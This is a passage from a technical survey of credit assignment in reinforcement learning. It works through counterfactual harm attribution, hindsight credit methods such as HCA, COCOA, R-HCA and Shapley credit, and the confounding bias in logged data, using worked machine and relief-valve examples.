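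Together, the two sources determine PN. The trial implies that 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. The patients who declined it and died already account for that 1.4%, since they are 2.8% of the half who declined. So none of the patients who took the drug would have died without it, and PN is exactly 1. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers to produce this result.

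A learning agent can rarely use this method on its own data. The patients' choices were informative because they depended on something the trial did not record. An agent's choice depends only on what it observes and a random draw, so once we know what it observed, its choice tells us nothing more about the hidden factors that affected the outcome. Records of human decisions may contain such information, but the hidden factors that influenced those decisions can also distort the averages, as a later section discusses.

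### Filling the gap by assumption

To give a single figure for blame, a method has to assume something about q. The most common assumption is monotonicity, which for the machine means that a slow start would never cause harm on a morning when a fast start would not. Under this assumption, q is 0.1 and the two probabilities of necessity are 2/3 and 0. The equation with U implicitly assumes monotonicity.

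Monotonicity is plausible if a fast start puts more strain on the same parts. It fails if a slow start can cause harm that a fast start would not, for instance by keeping the motor longer at a speed that makes it vibrate. Tian and Pearl show that some combinations of trial data and other records can refute monotonicity, but passing this check does not confirm it. When starts are randomised, the check requires only that fast starts have the higher harm rate, which is already known.

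We could instead assume that the luck affecting one start is independent of the luck affecting the other. Both starts would then end in harm on 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 of mornings, and the probabilities become 0.9 for the fast start and 0.7 for the slow one. Counterfactual Shapley credit, a hindsight method covered in the next section, relies on an independence assumption. Independence is hard to believe for this machine, because a worn valve makes harm more likely with either start.

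The table compares these assumptions with the opposite extreme, in which no morning is bad for both starts. The harm rate here is the share of all mornings on which one start would cause harm that the other would avoid.

| | Monotonicity (q = 0.1) | Independent luck (q = 0.03) | No overlap (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after a fast start: probability that a slow start would have avoided it | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1 |
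| Harm after a slow start: probability that a fast start would have avoided it | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Harm rate of the fast start relative to the slow one | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Harm rate of the slow start relative to the fast one | 0 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Average credit of a fast start relative to a slow one | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The last row does not change because lowering q raises both harm rates by the same amount, and the average credit depends only on the difference between them. Oberst and Sontag prove the equivalent for whole policies. The difference in expected reward between two policies can be divided among recorded episodes, and every causal model that fits the data gives the same total but may divide it differently.

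In ordinary training, a wrong assumption about q affects only the noise and does not bias the average credit, provided the harm rates are right. The variance of the fast start's return is 0.21. Counterfactual credit has a variance of 0.09 under monotonicity, 0.21 under independent luck, and 0.27 under the no-overlap assumption. Independent luck gives no reduction because the slow start's expected return is then −0.1 whatever happened that morning, so the comparison removes no luck. The claim that counterfactual credit is less noisy therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

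The assumption affects decisions once the objective includes harm. In the earlier example from Richens and colleagues, half of patients survive untreated and 80% survive under either treatment. A trial that records only survival cannot distinguish the two treatments, and each one's probability of killing a patient who would otherwise have lived could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. An agent with a harm penalty of λ = 2 would give a treatment if this probability were 0.1, since 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 for no treatment. If it were 0.2, the agent would leave patients untreated, since 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

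A cautious designer could penalise the largest harm that fits the data. Richens and colleagues note that tight upper bounds are available when the causal model is unknown. But for rare harms, the upper bound equals the action's total harm rate, which is 0.3 for the fast start. The designer could apply the same penalty without counterfactuals by giving every harm a larger negative reward.

### When there are more than two outcomes

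Monotonicity applies to binary outcomes. Many environments have more than two possible outcomes, and Oberst and Sontag show that the ambiguity then remains even if the agent knows every transition probability. In their example, one action leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an alternative action leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent took the first action and arrived in state 2.

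We can generate such results by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths and checking where a random number falls. Ordering the segments 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 3 produces identical data, but under the alternative, the random number that led to state 2 would have led to state 3 with the first order and state 4 with the second.

State 3 is a strange answer because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of i.

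Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. Each possible outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. To answer a counterfactual question, the method samples random numbers consistent with what happened, keeps them fixed, and recalculates the scores with the alternative's probabilities. In the four-state example, the agent would again have reached state 2 with probability 0.77 and state 4 with probability 0.23.

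With two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model again gives 2/3 and 0 for the machine. Gumbel-max has the advantage of working with any learned model that has discrete states. Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can distinguish the Gumbel-max model from another mechanism with the same probabilities, and they defend the stability condition by arguing that it matches causal intuition.

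One test of the method used simulated patients with sepsis, where the harm was death. The simulator tracked four vital signs, offered three treatments, and gave a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. The researchers built a model from 1,000 recorded episodes, leaving out blood glucose and whether the patient had diabetes, then trained a new policy on that model. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one that had produced the records, although the new policy was much worse. The average over counterfactual episodes similarly overestimated the new policy's performance.

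The individual counterfactuals were more useful. In 10% of the recorded episodes, the patient died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these patients, whose glucose was dangerously low. The new policy would have stopped treatment, and in all five sampled counterfactuals the patient went home. The model had learned that stopping treatment usually leads to discharge when the other three vital signs are normal.

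Oberst and Sontag propose using the method to choose cases for experts to review, and it did expose the flaw here. But assigning credit directly from the same counterfactuals would have meant blaming the recorded treatment for the death and crediting the decision to stop it.

### Penalising harm under an assumed correlation

Li and colleagues build such an assumption into training. They maximise the utility Y − β · HR, where Y is the outcome, HR is the harm rate relative to the reference action, and β is the penalty's weight. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising the outcome subject to a suitable cap on total harm.

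The harm rate depends on how an individual's outcomes under the two actions vary together, which the data do not show. Li and colleagues supply the missing link with a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. With their Gaussian copula the harm rate becomes

HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome after the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are those after the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All four means and standard deviations can be estimated from data, but the correlation ρ cannot, and the harm rate depends heavily on it. If an action raises the mean outcome by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% at ρ = 0, 16% at ρ = 0.5, and zero at ρ = 1. Li and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several values of ρ to see how much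 the conclusions change.

The algorithm first estimates the means and standard deviations by regression, computes the harm rate for each recorded decision, and subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome. It then learns a policy from the adjusted data with fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly trains a network to predict the current utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. Because the penalty changes only the data, other algorithms that learn from fixed records could replace fitted Q-iteration.

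Li and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The bound has three parts, which come from error in the estimated harm rate, error in the Q-iteration, and the arbitrary starting point. They assume that the estimated harm rate approaches the true one as data accumulate. If ρ is wrong, the estimate approaches the wrong value, and data from more patients do not correct it.

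In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 time steps, a small penalty reduced harm with little loss of score. In the linear environment, a policy trained without the penalty scored 2.304 with an average harm of 0.126, which measures the size of the harm, not its rate. A penalty of β = 0.1 lowered the score to 2.264 and the harm to 0.070. At β = 0.5, the score was 1.712 and the harm 0.043. At β = 0.9, the harm was still 0.043, but the score fell to 0.981, below the 1.548 that random choices achieved. In the nonlinear environment, β = 0.6 lowered the score from 3.780 to 3.741 and the harm from 0.096 to 0.067.

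These simulations leave out the difficult part of the problem by setting ρ to 1 and adding noise to the outcome in a way that fits this assumption. The noise therefore cancels when the two actions are compared. In the linear environment, the treatment does worse than the reference exactly when the state variable is above zero, and a learner could learn this from average outcomes alone. The results show that the algorithm can trade outcome against harm when its assumption is correct, but they don't show what happens when the assumption is wrong.

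The HIV application varies ρ. It uses 8,916 synthetic patients with monthly records over 60 months, and groups their drugs into four treatments, one of them the reference. Without a harm penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268, compared with 3.345 and 0.383 for the treatment choices in the records. The table gives the same two measures for the policies trained with the penalty.

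| Penalty β | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.324; 0.122 | 5.317; 0.126 | 5.701; 0.130 |
| 5 | 5.112; 0.081 | 5.085; 0.109 | 5.246; 0.113 |
| 7 | 5.095; 0.065 | 4.901; 0.065 | 5.066; 0.077 |

Li and colleagues summarise this as about 70% less harm with a comparable outcome when β exceeds 3. In the table, harm falls by 58% to 76% at those penalties, and the outcome falls by a noticeable 13% to 19%.

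It is harder to say how much real harm the penalty prevented, because no record contains a patient's outcome under two treatments in the same month. The harm rates instead come from the same formula that the algorithm used in training. Although that formula depends on ρ, the harm rate of the policy trained without the penalty is listed as 0.268 for all three values of ρ, so the comparison does not show how much the estimated harm of a fixed policy would change with the assumed value of ρ. The comparison also omits negative correlations, under which a patient who does badly on one treatment tends to do well on the other.

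### Inferring harm from an agent's behaviour

The same gap limits what an outside observer can learn about a trained agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who sees an agent's decisions and their results but not its internal workings. They assume that the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. They use "beliefs" to mean probabilities derived from that model.

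One of their theorems concerns how harmful a decision is according to the internal model. When an outcome is either good or bad, this harm is the probability that the default decision would turn out well and the chosen one badly. Bellot and colleagues conclude that behaviour determines this probability only approximately. However, their printed formula bounds the probability that both decisions turn out well. For a fast start compared with a slow one, it gives 0.6 to 0.7, although fast starts end in harm only 30% of the time. Applying Tian and Pearl's bounds to the paper's own definition gives 0.2 to 0.3, the same range as in the table for the machine.

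An observer can learn even less about fairness from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues define a fairness gap as how much expected utility would change, under the agent's internal model, if a person had belonged to a different group. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and the values of the gap that fit the agent's behaviour always span a range of width 1 that includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that a decision is unfair under the agent's model, whereas the lower bound of 0.2 shows that fast starts cause some harm under a correct model.

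Differences between internal models can also stay hidden until the environment changes. Bellot and colleagues describe two models for a medical AI that agree on every result seen in training. The AI is then used for patients taking a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high. In one model, the probability of success for these patients is 0.8 with treatment and 0.2 without. In the other, it is 0.4 with treatment and 0.8 without. Only an agent with the first model would treat these patients, and an observer could not tell from an agent's earlier behaviour which model it had learned.

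## Do hindsight methods blame actions that made no difference?

Hindsight methods judge an action by what happened later in the episode. Most don't need a structural causal model, because they compare averages over many episodes and don't estimate what would have happened in any single one. When their calculations are exact, an action that made no difference usually gets no credit on average. It can still get heavy blame in single episodes, and errors in the learned parts of the method can make misplaced blame permanent.

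### The hindsight ratio

A value function predicts what will follow from an action. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates how probable each action was, given what followed. Its method, HCA, uses a hindsight distribution h(a | s, y), the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state y. HCA divides this by π(a | s), the probability the policy assigned to a beforehand.

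Bayes' rule shows what the ratio measures:

h(a | s, y) = P(y | s, a) · π(a | s) / P(y | s)

Dividing both sides by π(a | s) gives

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

The right-hand side is the chance of reaching y after action a divided by the chance under the policy as a whole. The ratio is above 1 if the action makes y more likely, below 1 if less likely, and 1 if the action is irrelevant to y.

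The average reward after action a is a sum over later states, each weighted by P(y | s, a). Multiplying P(y | s) by the ratio gives the same weights, so HCA can calculate the value of an action from episodes that began with any action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ · h(a | s, sₖ)/π(a | s) · Rₖ ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and Rₖ is the reward in state sₖ, k steps later. The average runs over episodes in which the agent follows its policy, so one episode can update every action, including those the agent did not take. For the advantage, HCA uses the ratio minus 1, which removes any later reward that the action did not influence. A neural network learns h by predicting the action from the earlier and later states. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that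 this turns credit assignment into a supervised learning task.

In the machine example, 20% of starts end in harm, and three quarters of these harmful starts are fast. The policy gives each type of start a probability of 0.5, so after a harm the ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for a fast start and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for a slow one. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by the return of −1 gives the fast start −0.5 and the slow start +0.5, whichever one the controller chose. These values average −0.1 and +0.1 over all episodes, which are the correct advantages. With the one-parameter policy described earlier, the gradient estimate from a single episode has a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.0375 for the policy gradient with a baseline.

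HCA never assigns blame to the slow start here, but it does not determine whether a particular slow start contributed to the harm. It assigns the same credit after every harm, based on which starts usually precede harm.

Suppose the controller also switches on a green or red light at random, and the light has no effect on the machine. Half of all harms follow each colour, so both ratios are 1 and neither light gets any blame.

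### When the later state records the action

The lights receive no blame only if the later state does not reveal which one was on. Suppose the later state includes the machine's log of the start and the light. If harm follows a green light, the hindsight probability is 1 for green and 0 for red. The green light's ratio is then 2 and its credit is −1. The table shows the credit for each action when the controller took it and harm followed.

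| Action taken before the harm | Later state shows only the harm | Later state also contains the log |
|---|---|---|
| Fast start | −0.5 | −1 |
| Slow start | +0.5 | −1 |
| Green light | 0 | −1 |
| Red light | 0 | −1 |

With the log, every action receives the full penalty, as it would under REINFORCE without a baseline. More generally, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) show in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that if each sequence of actions leads with certainty to a different state, a slightly simplified HCA gives exactly the same gradient estimate as REINFORCE. This is because h is 1 for every action taken and 0 for every other, so the formula reduces to ∇ log π times the reward.

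Few environments meet this condition exactly, but many come close. A capable policy needs detailed observations, and camera images or continuous measurements usually contain traces of earlier actions. Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting credit spurious, because the action helped to reach the exact state where the reward was received but did not help to obtain the reward. In a tree-shaped environment, they varied how often different actions led to the same state. HCA's variance was as high as REINFORCE's when different actions never led to the same state, and fell as they did so more often.

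Another test of HCA used a one-dimensional version of the key task, with 100 steps between the key and the door and a treasure as the final reward. Since the state records whether the agent has the key, HCA credits the decision about the key for every apple. This made the signal from the treasure hard to detect. Even with exact hindsight probabilities, HCA did barely better than REINFORCE and did not learn to pick up the key consistently in the episodes available.

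This fault is noise, because the green light's credit is −1 when harm follows green and +1 when harm follows red, which averages to zero. A reward makes every action the agent took more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. The key experiment measured missed treasure rather than harm, but the formula applies to penalties in the same way.

One remedy is to keep irrelevant parts of the state out of the hindsight model. Schubert did this using expert knowledge of which variables affect later outcomes, and the modified method always beat the original in tasks with added irrelevant variables.

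A state can also contain too little information. If the later state is just "end of shift", both starts lead to it equally often. The ratio is then 1, so the fast start gets no blame for any harm whose penalty arrives at the end of the shift. More episodes don't correct this bias, because the credit stays at zero. Avoiding it requires a later state that predicts the reward so fully that also knowing the earlier action would not improve the prediction.

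### Harm that only one action can cause

Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed a version of HCA that uses the return z in place of a later state. It credits only the action taken, and the credit is (1 − π(a | s)/h(a | s, z)) · z. They prove that this is right on average, assuming every action remains possible after every return.

Some harms break this condition. Suppose slow starts never cause harm and fast starts cause it 30% of the time. After a harm, the start must have been fast, so h is 1. If half of starts are fast, the blame is (1 − 0.5) × (−1) = −0.5, and the average gradient is half the correct size. If 90% of starts are fast, the blame shrinks to −0.1 and the gradient to a tenth of the correct size. The method is therefore slowest to correct a dangerous habit when the habit is strongest. Meulemans and colleagues report that the return version is biased in many relevant environments,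 even with exact hindsight probabilities, and that it did poorly in their key task.

### Crediting rewards instead of states

Meulemans and colleagues' own method, COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis), looks at how an action changes the chance of a rewarding outcome u. The outcome can be the reward itself or a description of the object that produced it. The contribution coefficient is

w(s, a, u) = Σₖ P(uₖ = u | s, a) / Σₖ P(uₖ = u | s) − 1 = h(a | s, u)/π(a | s) − 1

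Both sums run over all later steps. The coefficient is positive if the action makes the outcome more frequent than it is under the policy, and zero if it makes no difference. The gradient estimate is

Σₜ [ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Rₜ + Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) Σₖ≥₁ w(sₜ, a, uₜ₊ₖ) Rₜ₊ₖ ]

This estimate is unbiased if the coefficients are exact and the outcome fully predicts the reward. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, for a single decision followed by a single reward, variance is lowest when the outcome contains no information beyond the reward. In the machine example, a reward of −1 contains no information about the light, so COCOA gives the light no blame even if the machine keeps a log.

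In the key task, COCOA with exact coefficients solved the problem almost immediately, because picking up the key does not change how many apples the agent finds. COCOA also beat the other methods when neural networks learned the coefficients.

But if COCOA uses only the reward as the outcome, it cannot distinguish between two events with the same reward. Suppose a power cut also gives a reward of −1 and happens on a fifth of mornings, whether the start is fast or slow. The expected number of −1 rewards is then 0.5 after a fast start and 0.3 after a slow one, with an average of 0.4. The fast start's coefficient is therefore 0.5/0.4 − 1 = 0.25. It gets credit of −0.25 for every power cut, even though it doesn't affect power cuts. It also gets only −0.25 for each harm that it makes more likely, instead of the −0.5 it would get if harms and power cuts had separate coefficients.

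The average is still correct, since 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.1. If power cuts are independent of the other harm, the variance of the gradient estimate falls from 0.01 to 0.005. With exact coefficients, merging equal penalties can improve learning while making the blame for individual events less accurate.

Learned coefficients, however, can be less accurate when two unrelated kinds of event give the same reward, because the hindsight model has to fit one probability to both. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one of the apple rewards, the reward-based version of COCOA did noticeably worse, but a version that used learned features of the rewarding object still did well. Safety penalties may be especially prone to this confusion, since an engineer might well assign −1 to every kind of accident.

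### Hindsight models that are wrong or out of date

If the hindsight model is inaccurate, HCA and COCOA give biased credit. Errors are likely because the correct hindsight probabilities depend on the policy, which keeps changing during training. Suppose the model learned its probabilities when the controller chose each start and each light half the time, but the controller now makes fast starts and uses the green light 80% of the time. The table shows the credit for each harm with the correct probabilities and with the old ones.

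| Action | Current probability | Credit with an up-to-date model | Credit with the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start | 80% | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| Slow start | 20% | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| Green light | 80% | 0 | +0.38 |
| Red light | 20% | 0 | −1.5 |

The old model assigns blame to the safer start and heavy blame to a light that does nothing. Every harm then makes fast starts and green lights more common, which moves the policy even further from the one the model learned. Negative rewards can therefore make this bias reinforce itself until the model catches up with the current policy. For the lights, a positive reward would instead pull the policy back towards an even split.

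Schubert found that learned hindsight models have difficulty keeping up with changes in the policy. Exact hindsight clearly beat the standard method on every task, but training the learned model on data from a different policy could make it worse. As a partial remedy, Alipov and colleagues proposed starting the model from the current policy's probabilities and having it learn only a correction to them. If later events give no information about the light, the correction should be zero however often the policy uses green. Schubert's experiments support this approach.

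Rare harms are also a problem because a model that conditions on the penalty can learn only from episodes in which harm occurred. With harm rates of 0.003 and 0.001, a thousand episodes contain about two harms. There is a one in sixteen chance that two harms both follow slow starts, and a model fitted to only those two would assign all the blame to slow starts, the safer action.

Inaccurate hindsight models can impair learning even when there is little noise to remove. Mesnard and colleagues tested both versions of HCA on the form of their key task that a standard method with a critic had solved perfectly. Agents trained with either version had trouble opening the door and even collecting the apples. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that the methods rely too heavily on imperfectly learned hindsight probabilities.

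### Penalties that arrive immediately

COCOA applies its coefficients only to later rewards. It credits the immediate reward Rₜ to the action just taken, as REINFORCE does. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make learning very noisy even with a perfect hindsight model.

The test is based on the decision to carry an umbrella in the morning. Each episode has 50 steps, but only the first action matters. The agent earns 0.02 at the end if that action suited the circumstances and −0.02 if it didn't. Every step before the last gives a random reward of either −0.08 or +0.12. When the reward is −0.08, COCOA makes the action just taken less likely, even though that action didn't affect the reward.

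Ramesh and colleagues' method, R-HCA, also weights immediate rewards by the hindsight ratio. A random reward of −0.08 is equally likely after either action, so the ratio is 1 and the reward has no effect on the policy. When both methods had exact hindsight models, COCOA learned the correct first action much more slowly than R-HCA.

They also compared the two methods on a single choice between two actions whose rewards averaged −0.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 5. When both actions were equally likely, the variance of the gradient estimate was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA. When the policy chose the better action 90% of the time, the variances were 2.17 and 0.01. R-HCA has lower variance because it averages COCOA's estimate over all the actions that could have produced the observed reward. In the machine example, the same averaging reduces the variance from 0.0475 to 0.01 if harm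 immediately follows a start.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the hindsight model is exact, R-HCA never has higher variance than COCOA for single decisions or when the only reward comes at the end. COCOA can have lower variance in some other environments, where noise in the immediate reward term offsets noise in later returns.

R-HCA also learned fastest in the umbrella task when it had to learn its hindsight model. In a game where a paddle catches a falling fruit, it did best when the paddle froze after four steps and the intermediate rewards were very noisy. With less noise, a standard method with a critic did best in nearly all conditions.

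The standard method also performed clearly better in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with frequent rewards for speed, tilt and leg contact. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the hindsight model's weights became misleading because the reward combined too many factors for the model to identify which action had produced it. R-HCA removes the noise in immediate blame but does not remove the bias from a poor hindsight model.

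### Using the future as a baseline

Mesnard and colleagues' Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA) puts information about the future into the baseline. A network reads the whole episode and produces a summary Φ, such as how well the teammate Megan played. A second network predicts the return from the situation and the summary. The action's credit is the actual return minus this prediction.

This is unbiased if the summary Φ is independent of the action taken, given the situation. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the credit also varies no more than it would with an ordinary value baseline. To enforce independence, they train another network to predict the action from the summary, and penalise the summary for making the action easier to predict.

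In the machine example, whether the valve was worn is a good summary. If an inspection reveals this afterwards, the harm rates given earlier make the baseline −0.7 for mornings with a worn valve and −0.075 for mornings without one. An unlucky slow start now gets credit of −0.3, compared with −0.8 under the ordinary baseline. The fast start's average credit is still −0.1, and the variance of the credit falls from 0.16 to 0.0975.

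Now suppose the summary reveals the start instead, perhaps through a recording of the motor's speed. The baseline becomes −0.3 after a fast start and −0.1 after a slow one:

- fast start: 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0
- slow start: 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0

The fast start has lost all the blame it deserved, because the baseline already includes the harm that fast starts cause. Within harmful episodes, the slow start receives more blame than the fast one. A partial leak removes less of the blame. If the summary indicates the correct start on 90% of mornings, the fast start's average credit is −0.036, so it loses nearly two thirds of its blame. The leak biases credit towards zero, so it weakens praise in the same way. With a negative reward, the controller keeps taking the dangerous action because the method attributes the harm to chance.

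Mesnard and colleagues observed this effect in a task where the agent had to match a number from −10 to 10. The reward was the negative squared error plus random noise, and the agent then received feedback about the number, its action and the noise. They note that a baseline using all this feedback would reduce the credit to zero and produce "a form of learned helplessness". With the independence penalty, CCA was largely unaffected by noise that badly hurt the ordinary policy gradient. It did worse when noise was very low, because the summary still leaked some information and CCA attributed part of the agent's own result to chance. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

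If a summary does leak information about the action, multiplying the baseline by π(a | s)/P(a | s, Φ) removes the bias, provided that no summary completely rules out an action. This correction can add enough variance to cancel the benefit, and it fails when the summary reveals the action with certainty, as the motor recording does.

Even with a perfectly independent summary, CCA can only estimate how often a start ends in harm when the valve is worn, not what would have happened on a particular morning.

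### Replacing actions one group at a time

The methods above call themselves counterfactual or build on that idea, but Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, object that they only condition on hindsight. Their own method simulates what would have happened with different actions. They set four criteria for credit:

1. Causal admissibility: an action that is not a cause gets zero credit.
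2. Causal power: an action that causes the reward gets some credit.
3. Causal normality: an action gets more credit if the alternatives it is compared with are more probable under a reference policy.
4. Causal effect scaling: with the same reference policy, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

To meet these criteria, the method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. It replaces different groups of the agent's actions with actions from the reference policy, usually the agent's own current policy. For each group Z, it calculates f(Z), the observed return minus the simulated one. The credit for the action at step t is the average change in f when that action joins a group:

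φₜ = Σ_Z |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)!/T! · [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)]

T is the number of actions, and the sum runs over all groups that do not contain action t. Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that this credit meets the four criteria and has the same expected policy gradient as the original return.

In Li, Lee and Bareinboim's Skill/Luck test, the first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever the agent does next. The last action should therefore get no credit on the luck branch, and only the ordinary advantage and the Shapley method gave it none. They also want the first action to get more credit on a successful skill run than on a luck run, and only their method gave it more.

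Whether the advantage fails the second requirement is debatable. Under the random policy in this test, both branches earn 0.5 on average, so zero is the right credit for improving that policy. The Shapley rule gives the first action 0.125 on a successful skill run. On a luck run it gives +0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, so the ordering that Li, Lee and Bareinboim want holds only if we average over the luck. If the loss were a harm, the Shapley rule would blame the choice of branch even though that choice had not made harm more likely.

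Training episodes lasted 100 steps. Without added noise, several earlier methods did as well as the Shapley method or better, though HCA failed because both branches ended in the same observation. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the Shapley method did best and all the others got worse.

A second test required up to 25 correct actions in a row and offered a smaller reward for stopping at any point. Every method started with one recorded success. Only the Shapley method, combined with replay of important episodes, worked beyond 10 steps. It needed fewer episodes than the others but not fewer simulated steps overall, because it simulated 16 alternatives for each episode.

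Credit also depends on the reference policy. In a small maze with a locked door, the successful run took 13 steps. Nearly every step got similar credit when the reference policy was random, whereas the steps after the door got almost none when it could already navigate but ignored walls. If the reference is the agent's own policy, a harmful action that the agent takes habitually will get little blame, as it would if credit were measured by the advantage.

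The simulation also needs an assumption about luck. If a simulated step has the same state and action as the recorded one, the method reuses the recorded result. Otherwise it draws a new result, which amounts to assuming the independent luck described earlier. Li, Lee and Bareinboim point out that any environment has a structural causal model with such independent noise, and say their assumption simply "selects this representation". For the machine, the table compares drawing the other start's result independently with using the equation in which one number, U, determines both results. Both columns use the controller's own even choice between starts as the reference.

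| Start | Outcome | Credit with fresh luck | Credit with the same luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Harm | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Fast | No harm | +0.05 | 0 |
| Slow | Harm | −0.35 | 0 |
| Slow | No harm | +0.15 | +0.11 |

Both columns average −0.1 for a fast start and +0.1 for a slow start, but the unlucky slow start gets substantial blame in the first column and none in the second.

One of the paper's examples appears to rely on shared luck. The outcome is the action, 0 or 1, plus a coin flip worth 0 or 100, and the paper gives the action's effect as exactly 1, with no variance. This is true only if the coin lands the same way for both actions. Unless the coin flip is part of the starting state, the simulation rule would flip the coin again when the action changes, and the outcomes could differ by about 100 in either direction.

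## What happens when a learned model misses a hidden cause?

Hindsight methods assign the wrong credit when their learned probabilities are inaccurate. They can also assign blame to the wrong action when the model fits its data perfectly, if a hidden confounder influenced both the actions in the data and their outcomes. More data of the same kind does not correct this second error.

### The relief valve

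Suppose operators at a plant can open a relief valve to let out pressure. High and low pressure are equally common. Nobody records the pressure, but operators can hear the pipes straining, so they open the valve in 90% of high-pressure moments and 10% of low-pressure ones. The table shows how often harm follows each valve position.

| | Valve open | Valve shut |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 40% | 60% |
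| Low pressure | 2% | 4% |
| All moments in the operators' logs | 36.2% | 9.6% |
| All moments, if the position were chosen at random | 21% | 32% |

Opening the valve makes harm less likely at either pressure. In the logs, however, harm is almost four times as common when the valve is open as when it is shut, because 90% of the openings happened at high pressure. The harm rate with the valve open is therefore 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.362.

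The logs show which outcomes accompany an open valve, but assigning credit requires knowing what opening the valve does, which is an interventional question. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write interventional probabilities with the word "do", so P(health | do(fruit)) is the probability that a sailor stays healthy if the whole crew has to eat fruit.

For a controller that opens the valve half the time, a model fitted to the logs gives opening the valve a credit of −0.133 and shutting it +0.133. The correct values are +0.055 and −0.055. An agent trained on this model would learn to keep the valve shut. The model predicts a harm rate of 9.6% for that policy, but the real rate would be 32%, higher than the operators' 22.9%.

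### When exploration removes the bias

If the agent chooses the valve position itself and the model receives the same observations as the agent, the agent's choices are related to the hidden pressure only through those observations. The agent's data then give the correct rates of 21% and 32%. For the same reason, a hidden cause adds noise to ordinary policy gradients but does not bias them when the agent learns from its own current experience.

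Logged data lack this protection if whoever chose the actions knew something that the log omits. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give a version of the earlier doctor example in which early warning signs and intuition affect the treatment but are missing from the medical record. The same can happen when one machine learns from another. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), the logged policy for a simulated hopping robot could observe the angle of the thigh joint but the learner could not, which hurt the performance of even strong methods for learning from another policy's data.

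Selecting records by their outcome can bring the bias back even when the actions were random. Suppose the plant files a record whenever harm occurs, and otherwise only when the valve was shut. Every valve opening on file then ended in harm, compared with 32% of the moments when it was shut. The decision to file a record is a collider, which is a common effect of two variables, in this case the valve's position and harm. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider can create an association between its causes or distort an existing one.

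Exploration also cannot separate the effects of things that always change together. If the control software sounds a horn every time it opens the valve, the model cannot learn from experience which of the two prevents harm.

### Models that see less than the policy

An agent's own data can be confounded if its policy uses information that its model does not receive. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. The agent has a partial model, which predicts the reward from the sequence of actions alone, without predicting which bear appears. Partial models save computation because they don't generate whole images of the future.

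If the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, the model predicts a reward of nearly 1 for visiting the forest and hugging. The correct average for hugging whatever appears is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. If staying home earns 0.6, an agent that plans with this model still goes to the forest, where even the best policy earns 0.5.

The agent hugged mostly when there was no danger, so a risky action looked safe. Rezende and colleagues note that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy. The valve example had the opposite error, where a protective action looked harmful because operators opened the valve mostly when there was danger.

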